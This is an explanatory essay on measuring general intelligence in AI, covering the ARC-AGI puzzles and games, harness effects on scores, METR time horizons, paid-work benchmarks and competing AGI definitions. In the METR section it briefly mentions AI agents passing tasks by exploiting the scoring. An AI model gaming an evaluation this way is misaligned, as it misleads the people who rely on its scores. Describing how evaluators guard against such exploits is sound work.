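Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

In an invented puzzle of this kind, the first grid in the first pair has a blue square outline and a blue zigzag. In the second grid, the inside of the square is yellow, so the rule might be to fill squares. But in the next pair, a square with a gap in one side stays empty, while a lopsided closed outline turns yellow inside. The rule must be to fill any outline that has no gap. The new grid contains a large rectangle with a gap and a small closed L-shape, so the answer fills only the L.

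Solving this puzzle requires knowing what an object is and what "inside" means, but nothing taught in school. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only such basic knowledge and gave each one its own rule, so that neither facts nor memorised answers would help much. A language model usually receives the grids as rows of digits, one digit per colour, so it can't immediately recognise whether an outline is closed.

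### How programs solved the grids

The first public contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles by program search. In program search, a programmer writes a library of operations, such as "rotate the grid" or "fill enclosed areas", and the computer tries combinations until one reproduces all the examples. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 sequences of two but a trillion sequences of six, so the method finds only short rules.

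In the 2024 contest, the best system reached 53.5 percent by training at test time. A neural network's weights normally stay fixed after release, but this system made rotated, mirrored and recoloured copies of each new puzzle's examples and trained the network on them before producing an answer. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes using this approach with a small network that started with no knowledge. The network trained for an hour and a half on one graphics card, using only ARC puzzles and no text from the web, and solved 44 percent of a public set.

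In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5 percent with far more computing power. The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 three months later. Its puzzles combine several rules or apply them in sequence, and they take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. In May 2025, the cheaper version of o3 that OpenAI had released to customers scored 3 percent on them.

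That year's contest winner, a team from Nvidia, got 24 percent with a fairly small model. Contest systems could spend at most $50 on computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. The winners trained their model on artificial puzzles beforehand, then trained it further at test time.

Others had more success with refinement loops, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the defining theme of the year. In one from the company Poetiq, described in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, a language model writes a program for each puzzle. The system runs the program, checks the result and has the model fix any errors. On the puzzle above, a first program might fill only squares. That program would fail on the second pair, and the model would try again. With GPT-5.2, Poetiq's system solved 75 percent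 of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in December 2025. A network can also refine its answer internally, without writing a program. ARC Prize gave its 2025 paper award to work on a network of this type. With only seven million weights, the network solved about 45 percent of ARC-AGI-1 but 8 percent of ARC-AGI-2.

On 4 December 2026, the foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25 percent. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85 percent, the threshold for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) says that the system ran offline on hidden puzzles, so it could not query a large company's model during the test. But contestants build their systems for these puzzles, much as IBM built Deep Blue for chess. Chen's score is good evidence that engineers now know how to solve ARC-AGI-2,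 but it gives little reason to think the winning program could do anything else.

Even old-fashioned program search has improved. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network, for less than a hundredth of a cent per puzzle. Combining their program with Nvidia's 2025 winner scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard.

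### Games without instructions

For ARC-AGI-3, which it launched in March 2026, the foundation replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help.

Players have to discover the controls and what counts as winning. This includes AI models, whose instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win". In an invented example, a key moves a red block by one cell. The player learns that grey cells stop the block and yellow cells vanish when the block touches them. The level ends when the last yellow cell is gone. On the next level, the grey cells might move too.

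Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to win sometimes by luck. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The games use no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Except for some opening levels, the designers rejected any level that a program pressing keys at random could win more than once in 10,000 tries. To check that two games were different enough, they looked for a single program that could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs. If they found one, the games were probably too similar.

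The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept 110 secret. The secret games are harder, and most of their rules do not appear in the public ones. The foundation tests commercial models on half of the secret games and reserves the other half for the contest.

To make sure that people could play the games, the foundation tried out 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public recruited in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, with no instructions and about 20 minutes. A game qualified if at least two of the ten completed every level. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100 percent of the games rests on this rule, so it doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games, which are the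 easier ones.

### Scoring by number of moves

A player who tries every key in every position may eventually win without understanding anything. The foundation therefore compares the number of moves a machine makes with a human baseline. For each level, it ranks the people who finished by how few moves they used and takes roughly the middle one. If that person needed *h* moves and the machine needed *a*, the level score is

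*S* = [min(1.15, *h*/*a*)]²

Squaring heavily penalizes wasted moves. A machine that uses twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25 percent, and one that uses ten times as many would get 1 percent, though the foundation stops a machine at five times the baseline, where it would get 4 percent. Later levels count for more, with a weight of 1 for the first, 2 for the second and so on. Suppose a machine plays a five-level game as follows.

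| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Machine | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 moves | 8 moves | 132% |
| 2 | 20 moves | 20 moves | 100% |
| 3 | 20 moves | 40 moves | 25% |
| 4 | 30 moves | 60 moves | 25% |
| 5 | 40 moves | not finished | 0% |

On level 1, *h*/*a* is 1.25, which the formula caps at 1.15 and then squares. The weighted total is 1.32 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 + 0 = 5.07. Dividing by 15, the sum of the weights, gives a game score of 34 percent, even though the machine finished four of the five levels. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15, or 67 percent, so speed on early levels can't fully make up for failing the last one. The final result is the average score across all games.

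The paper's text and its formula are inconsistent about the limit on a level's score. The text caps each level at 115 percent, which would lower this example's score to 33 percent. The difference hardly mattered in March, when no machine came near the baseline, but it affects how far a machine's fast play on some levels can make up for slow play on others.

The score also doesn't count how long a machine computes between moves or how much that costs. People earned a bonus for finishing a game but not for saving moves, so the human baseline is probably somewhat easier to beat than if they had tried to use fewer.

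### From under 1 percent to 100

| Model | 2026 | Standard harness | Company's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% or 81.2% | not reported |
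| Gemini 4 Argon | by December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Progress was slow at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7, and neither model beat Opus 4.6. Then, in July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the secret games, about fifteen times the best score in March. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September, about eight times Sol's score. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score.

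Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness. Faisal puts its score at 81.2 percent and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put it at 79 percent in November, both well above GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3 percent.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. It did this by writing down the rules of each game in its own shorthand. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers earned at most about $21 a game, including the bonus.

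### How much did the harness do?

When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the figure "scandalous" for a model so good at code and other work. OpenAI was also puzzled, because the model had solved an old problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. On 29 July, OpenAI attributed the score to the official harness, which had deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and left it only brief notes and a record of its moves. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 grids would fit.

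OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said that general settings available to every customer are fair, and that software built for the benchmark is not. (The comparison in that title is doubtful, since Opus 5's 30.2 percent appears to come from the harder secret games.)

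The foundation has since reported some models' scores both ways. Its standard harness passes on only the notes a model chooses to keep, while a "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent through the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7 percent on the standard harness at maximum effort. This is a little strange if the adapter helps by preserving reasoning, since there should have been hardly any to preserve. The adapter may help more by giving the model better access to its earlier moves.

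Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8, and Constantin is right that this mixes two test setups. But the title understates the model's effect. The model and the harness both made a large difference. Moving from Sol to Astra added 55 points on the standard harness. With reasoning preserved, the same move added about 60, even though Sol had played the easier games. Changing the harness added 25 points for Sol and 37 for Astra.

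A harness can raise scores much more when its designers know the games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against earlier play and use it to plan moves. Sol's score on the public games rose to 95.35 percent, although the procedure allowed a second run on any game below 80 percent and kept the better result. The foundation already distrusted such figures, having shown that with a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0 on another.

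Purpose-built systems can cope with hidden games too, however. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent.

Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapter seems better for comparing machines with people. The standard harness treats every company's model the same way, but it penalises models that developers trained to rely on saved reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon loses almost half its score under the standard harness. The adapters, however, bring the test close to saturation, with scores of 97.5, 99.9 and 100 percent.

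### Had the models practised?

The foundation suspects that models did well on the first two versions partly because they had trained on similar puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those digits. But the prompt contained only digits and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours.

This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC-AGI material. The foundation published hundreds of puzzles for training, and people have discussed them online for years, so it isn't evidence of cheating. Knowing that 3 means green also doesn't reveal the rule of a hidden puzzle.

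*ARC-AGI-3* describes a more serious possibility. A developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically and train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the model would have trained on most kinds of rule the puzzle designers are likely to use. Even if no hidden puzzle leaked, few would be new to the model in any important way. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. By Chollet's definition, such a model deserves little credit, since it acquired most of the skill before the test.

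The same could have happened with ARC-AGI-3, since developers can generate games as well as puzzles. The designers made this harder by publishing few games and giving the secret ones different rules, but outsiders can't check what Astra trained on. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, regrets that so little is known about how the system works, but he considers its use of explicit rules a real advance, though not proof of AGI.

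Practice is also a poor explanation for the jump in OpenAI's July experiment. Sol's weights stayed the same when the two settings changed, so it must already have had abilities that it didn't show in the first test.

### Did the tests detect something new?

The foundation credits its benchmark with pinpointing the arrival of reasoning systems in 2024 (ARC Prize, 2025). There is a good case for this. Ordinary language models had grown enormously since 2019 without making much progress on ARC-AGI-1, and they still do poorly on it. In December 2024, o3 did well, and models that reason in steps soon proved much better at programming and mathematics too. Someone who took o3's score seriously at the time would have had early warning of a real change.

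ARC-AGI-3 was less reliable. In July, Sol's official score suggested that it could barely handle an unfamiliar game. But OpenAI cites a user's run in which Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. Scores had improved greatly by September. The improvement was real, but the official results had made the starting point look worse than it was.

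### What the foundation expected

When it introduced ARC-AGI-3, the foundation also wrote that a model's ability to reason, unlike a person's, was tied to its knowledge of a subject, and that the latest models had "limited ability to cover novel domains". According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the foundation presented the scores below 1 percent as a sign of how far AI was from human adaptability.

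Less than six months later, a model called Astra needed fewer moves than most people in games it had never seen. The foundation had said a machine would beat ARC-AGI-3 by matching human efficiency across the private games. Astra did this on the set used for commercial models, if the adapter counts. The claim about novel domains now holds only if Astra had practised on very similar games, which the foundation has not shown.

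The foundation was also wrong about the test setup. It had said that the format in which models received the games was not limiting their performance, because models could get through some of the games with a suitable harness. That showed the models could read the grids, but they could still have been losing most of their score because the setup deleted their reasoning.

Two of the foundation's other statements have held up better. It expected the best general ideas from outside harnesses to end up inside the companies' products, and saved reasoning and summaries are now standard settings. It also wrote that models can automate work where they have enough knowledge and a program can check the answers. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 fit both conditions well. They would also refute its statement that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were "still well outside our reach"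 if a proof that nobody yet understands can shift a paradigm.

### A moving target

The foundation says that its tests measure the gap between current AI and human-level AGI, and calls this gap "definitionally a moving target". The gap changes as AI improves, but the foundation's definition of AGI has stayed much the same. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

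The foundation designs each new test around whatever current systems do badly, and it tried out early versions of the ARC-AGI-3 games on AI systems before settling the design. A low first score is therefore almost guaranteed, as it was for Humanity's Last Exam, and can't show how large the gap is. A high score can't show that the gap has closed either, because the next test will be built around the remaining weaknesses. Samuel Albanie reacted to GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score with "arc-agi-3 is dead long live arc-agi-4", as quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

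Chollet proposed an end point for the series in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On this view, the most useful evidence is how hard the designers have to work to find such tasks, and their records suggest it is getting harder. People needed about 30 seconds for a puzzle in the first version and five minutes in the second. A successful attempt at a game in the third took a median of about eight minutes, and many testers failed. Games with several levels take longer than single puzzles, but the tasks described as "easy for people" are clearly more demanding than they were in 2019.

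Grids may be running out as a source of tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. But they leave out most of what people see and handle, and Astra still did far worse than people at judging whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. Everyday scenes can therefore still supply such tasks, at least for now.

The foundation has chosen a different direction for ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says it plans to launch in early 2027. The test will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones. Inventing is hard for most people too. If untrained testers can do the new tasks in a few minutes, the series will still be easy for people, as originally promised. If only exceptional people can do them, a low machine score will no longer show that AI lacks something ordinary people have.

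## What yardsticks are used now, and do they show that machines have general intelligence?

As evaluators run out of exam questions and puzzles that are hard enough for machines, they are starting to test them on real jobs. A job that takes a skilled person a week gives a machine many chances to fail, and its difficulty is easier to picture than a grid puzzle's. Some newer measures track the longest job a machine can finish, or whether a client would accept the result. Others combine dozens of benchmarks into one scale. People can accept all of these measurements and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

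### Difficulty in hours

In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues at METR proposed rating AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length means the time a skilled person would need, and it is used as a measure of the task's difficulty. The system itself typically works several times faster than a person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times people on tasks and tests AI agents on them. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is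 √(1 × 4), or two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task. Each AI agent tries each task six times, and reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring.

METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *b* × (log *h* − log *t*)

Here *p* is the probability of success on a task that takes people time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, this is the Rasch model from the arithmetic quiz, where log *h* is the ability and log *t* is the difficulty. Rasch's method estimates difficulty from the test-takers' answers, but METR bases it on how long the tasks take people. METR therefore assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for machines.

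When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50 percent. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model should succeed 80 percent of the time on half-hour tasks and 20 percent of the time on eight-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is a quarter of its 50 percent horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different curve, in which an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of work. With *h* still at two hours, that curve would give an 80 percent horizon of about 39 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

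A model with a 50 percent chance of success on tasks of a given length can still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gave it the same kind of two-hour job every day might have seen it succeed every time or fail every time.

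### From four minutes to 27 hours

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Horizons grow a little more than threefold in a year at the older rate and tenfold at the newer one.

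These horizons have also become harder to measure. METR (2026) expanded its test suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The newest models already failed relatively few tasks, so the point where a model's curve crosses 50 percent depends on a handful of the longest tasks, or lies beyond all of them. In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that suite. Longer tasks help, but they are expensive. Timing two people on each of fifty 40-hour tasks would take 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work for one person.

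The November update added much longer tasks, which made the 27-hour figure possible, and some open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new tests of AI, and in another they had to score philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests clearly useful, and the models scored the arguments worse than people did. A program can't mark this kind of work, so evaluators need skilled people to judge the results as well as to set the tasks. The 27-hour figure covers only tasks whose answers can be checked.

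Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the trend. If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If METR's testers as a group were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported ten-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 4 and 23 hours.

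METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. Including those attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. On the other hand, METR's testers don't know the project beforehand, so they are slower than someone who works on it every day, and tasks look longer than they would for that person. AI is therefore being compared with a new hire or a freelancer. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger testers, which could change the trend, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

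Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard, either. Going from 3 minutes to 30 and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold increases, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that the first was much easier for AI systems, so a steady doubling doesn't necessarily mean steady progress in ability.

### Do the horizons hold in offices?

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite standard of success. Most jobs are messier. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and also when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of valuable work.

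Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the difference is enormous. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how well their models handle employees' real requests. Naam compares these with an estimate that the best models of September 2026 should have had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes).

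However, the estimate of 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from a different index of AI ability, not a METR measurement, and it looks too high. METR's longest horizon two months later was about the same length at 50 percent success, and the horizon at 80 percent has to be shorter. If the 80 percent horizon were a quarter as long, as on the curve above, it would be about seven hours, and the gap with OpenAI's figure would shrink from 133 times to about 34.

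Some of the remaining gap could come from requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum. Suppose 15 percent of requests fail because a file is missing or the instructions contradict each other. To succeed on 80 percent of all requests, a model must then succeed on 94 percent of the others. For the model with a two-hour horizon, that shortens the 80 percent horizon from 30 minutes to seven and a half. If more than 20 percent of requests were impossible, no model could have an 80 percent horizon. Still, Naam is probably right that horizons from tidy tasks are much longer than those from office work. A model with a 27-hour horizon would often fail if a manager left it alone with three working days of office work.

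### Work that someone would pay for

In autumn 2025, two tests of paid work produced very different results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covered 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts compared a model's result with a professional's without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 71 percent for GPT-5.2.

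*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animations and small games. It reported that the best agent produced work a reasonable client would accept on only 2.5 percent of them. These scores are about a year old and are poor guides to the systems of late 2026, but the reasons for the disagreement still apply.

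The projects in the Remote Labor Index were longer, averaging nearly 29 hours of human work compared with about seven for GDPval's tasks. Many required looking closely at drawings or video, which language models do less well than writing. The scoring also differed. GDPval's graders chose the better of two documents, so a model could win with a flawed one if the professional's was worse. A client has to decide whether to accept the work, and will reject even a good animation if the file doesn't open. The freelancers' work in the index had already passed one real test, because somebody had paid for it.

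GDPx is a newer test whose designers reject GDPval's way of choosing occupations. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that AI's effects are very unevenly distributed, so a test of the best models should concentrate on fields where those models are worth their price. Their 206 tasks cover chip design, law, biology and eight other fields, but leave out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to track which model is most valuable to a bank or a chip company, but choosing fields for their high expected impact makes the test less suitable for finding out whether a model is general.

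Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65 percent against the standards Epoch sets for its employees. Hong (2026) reported that in a later round none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard. An average of 65 percent could mean that an employee needs an hour to correct a draft or has to start it again, depending on what is missing.

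Epoch is one small research institute, so its tasks are a narrow sample of the work employers need, and its staff both set and marked them. But the tasks include finding out what the job requires, which most benchmarks leave out.

### One number from many tests

A single benchmark can compare only the models that took it, and most models from 2023 never took the tests of 2026. Epoch's Capabilities Index compares models across benchmarks by extending the Rasch approach from single questions to whole benchmarks. It assigns each model one ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness. Suppose model A scored 90 percent on an old test and 30 percent on a new one, while model B took only the new test and scored 50 percent. If both tests are equally steep, B would have scored about 95 percent on the old one.

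Combining benchmarks into one index works if one ability explains performance on every benchmark, which is only roughly true. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scores 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scores 164 to Fable's 167. If the index contained more software benchmarks and fewer mathematical ones, Fable could well be ahead overall.

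The size of a gap on such a scale is even less certain than the ranking. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius. Suppose three successive models score 100, 110 and 120 on an index, which looks like steady progress. Replacing each score *x* with 2^(*x*/10) gives 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096, which looks like accelerating progress. Both scales rank the models identically, and the test results alone can't show which spacing is right. Time horizons have the same problem. Hours of human work are equal units of time, but nobody has shown that each extra hour, or each doubling, requires the same increase in ability.

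Claims that AI progress has sped up are easier to defend for programming and mathematics than for other tasks. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, where a program can check the answers and developers have focused much of their training. Epoch cautions that other abilities may not have sped up in the same way.

Some researchers try to predict success from what a task requires. In 2025, a team that included José Hernández-Orallo, a co-creator of the C-test, proposed rating each question on 18 scales, such as how much knowledge or attention it demands. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which its success rate falls to half. The result is a profile instead of one number, and researchers can use it to predict how the model will do on a new question. But a language model assigns the ratings, and the method assumes that the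 scales capture whatever makes a question hard for a machine. For example, a scale for logical reasoning would not measure difficulty caused by how a question's words split into tokens.

*BRIDGE* (2026) works in the other direction, estimating how long a task would take people from how well models do on it. This could avoid the need to time people on every new benchmark, but it depends on the same tasks being hard for people and machines. Almost any program can multiply two ten-digit numbers, so a method like this might produce an estimate of only seconds for a person to do it.

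### What would count as AGI?

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This ties AGI to something economists can partly measure, but leaves open whether physical work counts and which humans the machine has to outperform. Whether a system counts as AGI also depends on the economy at the time. If machines took over most office work and people moved into nursing and plumbing, "most economically valuable work" would refer to a different set of tasks.

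Google DeepMind's 2023 scheme rates a system's performance separately from its generality. The performance levels are "emerging" (about equal to an unskilled person), "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" (the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults), and "superhuman". Under this scheme, AlphaGo was "virtuoso" at one game, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was general but only "emerging". The scheme replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a machine has general intelligence with several smaller questions, but someone still has to choose which tasks a system must do to count as "general".

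Shane Legg, who devised the universal intelligence formula with Hutter and later co-founded DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do. Such an agent need not match an expert at anything.

 

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sets a much higher standard. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), by general intelligence he means a system with the full range of human mental abilities. The article also reports that he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

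Passing Hassabis's test would be strong evidence of originality if the developers filtered the training data properly, because the answer could not be in it. They would have to remove every later text, including annotated modern editions of older works. Einstein had published some of the key ideas by 1911, so the machine would still start with good hints. Like Turing's game, the test is at best a sufficient condition for general intelligence, since almost every human would fail it.

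| Proposal | What the machine must do | Would a typical adult qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | No |
| DeepMind's "competent" level | Match the median skilled adult at most mental tasks | Probably not |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Do the mental tasks people typically can | Yes |
| Hassabis's 1911 test | Derive general relativity | No |

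### The case that AGI is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that machines already have general intelligence. The four are professors at the University of California, San Diego, in fields ranging from philosophy to computer science. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" we have "artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

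The article assumes that people have general intelligence. No person can do everything, and people have general intelligence in different degrees, so a definition that demands perfection or mastery of every field would exclude everyone. We also judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without inspecting their brains. By the same standard, the evidence for general intelligence in language models covers conversation, mathematics, science, programming and literature. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 have strengthened this case since the article came out.

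Chen and colleagues also criticise sceptics who predict failure just beyond whatever machines have achieved so far, calling this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". This criticism is fair to some sceptics, but not to those who point to specific failures already observed.

Those failures are the best reason to doubt the conclusion. Many adults can't do calculus, but nearly all can remember last week and judge whether a car fits into a space. GPT-6 Astra did far worse than people on everyday scenes, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories. Chen and colleagues can reply, correctly, that a person with amnesia or poor sight is still generally intelligent. But such a person usually has the other ordinary abilities, and nobody has a complete list of what a language model lacks.

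Epoch's results are weaker evidence against general intelligence in machines than they seem, because most adults would also fail to meet the standard for Epoch's researchers. It would be better to compare a model with a capable new employee after three months in the job, because people learn from corrections, while a model's weights normally stay fixed.

Another reply is that we can explain the behaviour of language models in a way we cannot explain people's, because engineers built the models and know that training rewards them for predicting text. But knowing how a model was trained does not show whether it has memorised the answer to a sum or learned to add.

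Expert opinion is weaker evidence than people sometimes suggest. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* cites a March 2025 survey in which 76 percent of leading AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey asked whether a method would lead to AGI, not whether machines already had it, and the respondents had not seen the systems of 2026.

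In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) takes a position in between, defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. This definition excludes physical work and most of what many jobs involve. Mollick judges Claude Fable 5.2 to be only "almost" AGI by this definition, because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

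### Facts and words

If both sides had a complete and accurate list of what a model can do, how reliably and at what cost, any remaining dispute would be about what "general intelligence" means.

Such a list would show whether a model can run a month-long project without help, whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to tasks that need judgment, and whether a model can learn a job the way a new employee does. Naam and the forecasters Naam criticises disagree about facts like these, and more data from companies would help settle them.

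The list would not show whether AGI requires a body, whether a machine should match a typical adult or an expert in every field, or whether a notebook counts as memory. The same machine could qualify as AGI under only one of two definitions, Legg's minimal AGI and the one in OpenAI's charter, even if everyone agreed on what it could do. Someone who thinks, as Chollet does, that intelligence is efficient learning could accept every item on the list and still ask how much training the machine needed.

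Many arguments mix the two kinds of question. Chen and colleagues, for example, are recommending a use of the word when they say that perfection is not required, but making a factual claim when they say that the models' abilities are broad. Guo and colleagues' results are directly relevant to that claim.

### A contract that depended on the answer

For several years, the definition of AGI affected a very large business deal. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it.

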